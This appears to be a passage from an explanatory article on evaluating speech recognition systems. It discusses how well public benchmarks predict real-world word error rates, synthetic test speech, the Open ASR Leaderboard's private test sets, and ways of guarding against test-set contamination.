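A narrow interval means that the result would be similar with other speakers from the same source, but next year's calls may differ from this year's. To find out whether they do, the company has to draw new random samples after it starts using a system, transcribe them under the same rules, and compare the results with the forecast.

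The rejected systems should also be run on the new samples, because testing only the chosen system can show whether it reached the expected WER but not whether it was the right choice. The weights also need checking. If speakerphone calls grow from 3% to 10% of words at the expense of quiet lines, the WER in the earlier example rises from 8.0% to 9.5%, even though the system is no worse in any condition.

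In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues at Facebook (2020) tested whether public benchmarks could predict results on a company's own difficult recordings. They trained the same 270-million-parameter design on five public collections, separately and then together. They tested each model on the public sets and on a private set of recordings from public social media videos, which they had sorted into clean, noisy and extreme. The table gives the WER without a separate language model. The last column is the mean of the three video sets.

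| Training data | Average of public tests (%) | TED-LIUM alone (%) | Facebook's videos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal text read aloud | 50.4 | 42.1 | 73.2 |
| Common Voice | 31.2 | 47.0 | 69.8 |
| Telephone conversations | 20.6 | 12.4 | 35.8 |
| TED-LIUM | 20.0 | 7.9 | 33.4 |
| LibriSpeech | 17.4 | 13.0 | 38.8 |
| All five, with added noise | 6.8 | 5.8 | 23.3 |
| All five | 6.6 | 5.7 | 23.8 |

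Likhomanenko and colleagues concluded that the average over enough benchmarks is a good proxy for performance on real noisy recordings. The average does separate the models trained on all the datasets from the rest. But it ranks the model trained on LibriSpeech third, and that model ranks fifth on the videos. The model's public average is helped by the inclusion of LibriSpeech among the benchmarks.

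The researchers also measured how well each public test predicted the video results on its own. TED-LIUM was best, with an r² of 0.9, so it accounted for 90% of the variation between models. Common Voice was worst, with 0.2, probably because the model trained on Common Voice had a WER of 15.4% on that benchmark but 69.8% on the videos. A test predicts poorly when only some of the models have trained on recordings like those in the test.

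For the seven models in the table, the public average accounts for about 86% of the variation. TED-LIUM, the best single test, accounts for about 96%, but nobody could have known beforehand which test would do best.

This is weak evidence about today's rankings because all the models share one design and much of the correlation comes from the two worst. The two best models, which are 0.2 points apart on the public average, swap ranks on the videos. Likhomanenko and colleagues called for a larger study. The experiment also shows that a public average can rank models fairly well and still predict their error rates poorly. The model trained on all five collections made 3.6 times as many errors on the videos as on the public tests.

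Most of those errors occurred because the videos were hard to transcribe. A model trained on 5,000 hours of Facebook's own videos still had a WER of 20.5%. The model trained on all five collections reached the same WER after further training on just one hour of video. A company with a few hours of transcribed calls may therefore gain a lot by training on some of them, but it needs different speakers for the test.

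Ranking by an average has since become common. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* mentions a 2022 proposal to average the results from several public sets, which is also how the Open ASR Leaderboard ranks systems. Little published evidence shows how well these averages predict performance in use. Alibaba, Hume AI and others have compared scores on public and private test sets, but a private set is also just a sample that somebody chose.

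The most careful recent check concerns a narrower question, whether synthetic speech can replace real recordings in a test. Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings from Common Voice. They set four standards before calculating any results:

- **Ranking:** Kendall's τ is at least 0.8, and at least 90% of the pairs of systems that clearly differ keep their order. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by all pairs. With five systems there are ten pairs, so one reversal gives 0.8.
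- **Error rate:** the two WERs are within 2 points of each other for at least 80% of the systems.
- **Difficulty:** the same sentences tend to cause errors in both versions, with a rank correlation of at least 0.6, and no more than 20% of cases have an error only in the synthetic version.
- **Calibration:** a straight-line formula fitted to the other systems predicts a system's real WER to within 3 points on average.

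They also calculated how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate the real WER as well as each synthetic set did. The table shows some of the results for 19 recognisers.

| Version of the recordings | Kendall's τ | Mean difference in WER (points) | Worth in real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCPM2, built-in voice | 0.78 | 13.4 | 2 |
| VoxCPM2, copy of the speaker's voice | 0.85 | 9.3 | 4 |
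| XTTS, built-in voice | 0.80 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Chatterbox, copy of the voice and recording channel | 0.91 | 1.9 | 70 |
| The same real recordings | 1 | 0 | 309 |

The copies of speakers' voices made with VoxCPM2 ranked the systems fairly well and had the best agreement on which sentences are hard. But the systems recognise the copied speech so easily that four real recordings would estimate the word error rate equally well. Such a test might be enough for a company that only wants to discard weak systems, but not for one that has promised customers a certain accuracy.

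Even the good rankings need caution, because the 19 recognisers range from the smallest Whisper model to one of the largest, and such different systems are easier to rank than the close rivals at the top of a leaderboard. Tuncer and colleagues also predicted results on another set of read sentences, not on conversations in use. Their standards are still a good model for a company checking its own forecasts, because the company has to decide what counts as a failure before it knows the result.

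### The leaderboard's private track

A test predicts performance in use less well once developers can train on it or tune their models to it. In May 2026, Hugging Face launched a private track on the Open ASR Leaderboard to try to prevent this. The data companies Appen and DataoceanAI supplied 11 test sets totaling 29.7 hours of English speech. Six contain read speech and five contain conversation, with American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents.

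Hugging Face runs the private tests itself. It publishes an overall average, in which each supplier counts for half, and separate averages for scripted speech, conversation, American accents and other accents. It does not publish scores for individual splits, so that developers cannot tune their models to one supplier or accent. As a result, a buyer with Indian customers cannot see the result for Indian English.

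The leaderboard's default average leaves out the private sets. Appen reports that when users include them, Zoom's Scribe v1 rises from fourth to first, with an average WER of 6.24%, while the public leader, IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B, drops one place. Appen interprets such changes as a sign that some models' public scores overstate their abilities. But Granite's drop shows only that Zoom's model overtook it. Appen's list of the public top five also puts Canary Qwen fourth and omits Zoom's model, so that list and the ranking with Zoom's model in fourth may come from different dates or selections of models.

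On the private sets alone, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B led with 8.46%, followed by AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro with 8.81% and Zoom's model with 9.12%. None of the public top five was in the private top three. The combined average partly hides this difference because the private sets contribute only two of its columns.

These sets are unexposed, but they are not recordings of customers. Appen recruited speakers for particular accents and devices and designed the prompts to produce hesitations and changes of speaker. Recordings that failed a check for noise and technical quality had to be re-recorded, but the product would still receive real calls with the same faults.

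In November, Hugging Face added two accents that were not among the original five, Egyptian and Nigerian English. Bezzam announced them with staff from Liva AI.

Splitting a test set into public and private parts can also help reveal whether a model has been fitted to the public part. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, describes new Indian English and Hindi sets that are split this way, with no speakers in common between the parts. The two sets include 4,888 speakers in all. If most models do equally well on both parts and one does much better on the public part, its developers have probably trained it on that part or tuned it to that part. If the public and private recordings came from unrelated sets, the difference in scores could come from the recordings instead.

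### Can anyone trust a test they cannot see?

People outside Hugging Face cannot check the private transcripts. This is a serious drawback, since researchers found the many mistakes in VoxPopuli only because its recordings and transcripts are public. Hugging Face has published sample recordings and the length, accent and style of each split, and says it looked for noisy recordings and mismatched transcripts. That is better than a test a developer runs on its own model, but outsiders still have to trust the transcripts. An independent auditor could check a random sample without publishing it. The test set's owner could also release old recordings when it replaces them, so that others could check past results.

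Another objection, raised by Olewave researcher Wei Chu in a comment on the announcement, is that the two suppliers also sell training data to speech recognition developers. Hugging Face had asked them not to sell the test recordings, but it accepts that a model could benefit from similar ones. It replies that having several suppliers balances out the advantage and that the default average excludes the private sets.

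Balancing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If training on Appen's other recordings lowers a model's WER on Appen's half by one point, the private average still improves by half a point, which is more than the 0.35-point gap between the top two models. A developer that buys from both suppliers could gain on both halves.

Testing a commercial system can also expose the audio to its provider. Hugging Face evaluates such systems through their online interfaces, so Zoom and AssemblyAI have presumably received the private recordings, though not the transcripts. A company that tests commercial systems on its own calls should have a contract that bars the provider from keeping the audio or training on it.

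### Hidden servers

The organisers of the ML-SUPERB 2.0 competition avoided this exposure by having teams upload their models to a server with no internet connection. The server transcribed and scored the recordings. Chen and colleagues let the teams see only the final scores, not the audio, the reference transcripts or even their own models' outputs. They also kept secret which accents and dialects the test contained. The competition covered 149 languages and 93 accents and dialects, and three teams submitted five systems.

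The lack of an internet connection excluded every system available only as an online service. Models also had to fit in about 46 gigabytes of graphics memory. A company could use the same method to compare open models on its own calls, but not to compare them with most commercial services.

Keeping the test files secret does not guarantee that the recordings are new to the models. Chen and colleagues assembled the test from existing collections, and teams could train on almost any data, so a model might have trained on some of the test recordings without its developers knowing. Repeated scoring also reveals information, since a team that submits 20 versions and keeps the best one is choosing partly by luck. Limiting submissions helps with repeated scoring, and using new recordings helps with both problems.

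### Recordings newer than the models

A model cannot have trained on a recording made after its developers finished collecting data, so Lebryk and colleagues used recent recordings to test for benchmark optimisation. These were the parliamentary speeches from June 2026 and new audiobook recordings by 14 volunteers who had published nothing before the cutoff of any model in the test. Using new readers matters because a model might have trained on older recordings of a familiar narrator's voice.

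They advise against randomly splitting one collection of recordings into training and test sets. They say the two sets should differ at least in date or speaker, and they would prefer the main published scores to come from tests that stay private.

Once new test recordings are online, the next generation of models may train on them, and developers do not always publish the date on which they stopped collecting data. A private test also becomes less representative of current use as a company's products, customers and phone software change. The only way to fix either problem is to keep replacing the recordings.

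Replacing test recordings makes scores from different dates hard to compare, because the new recordings may be easier or harder. A company can check for this by running one open model, with unchanged weights and settings, on every version of the test. Suppose that model's WER is 10% on the January recordings and 11% on the July ones, while the company's commercial system goes from 8.0% to 8.8%. Both error rates have risen by a tenth, so the July recordings are probably harder and the commercial system probably has not become worse. If the open model had stayed at 10%, the company would have reason to ask its provider what had changed.
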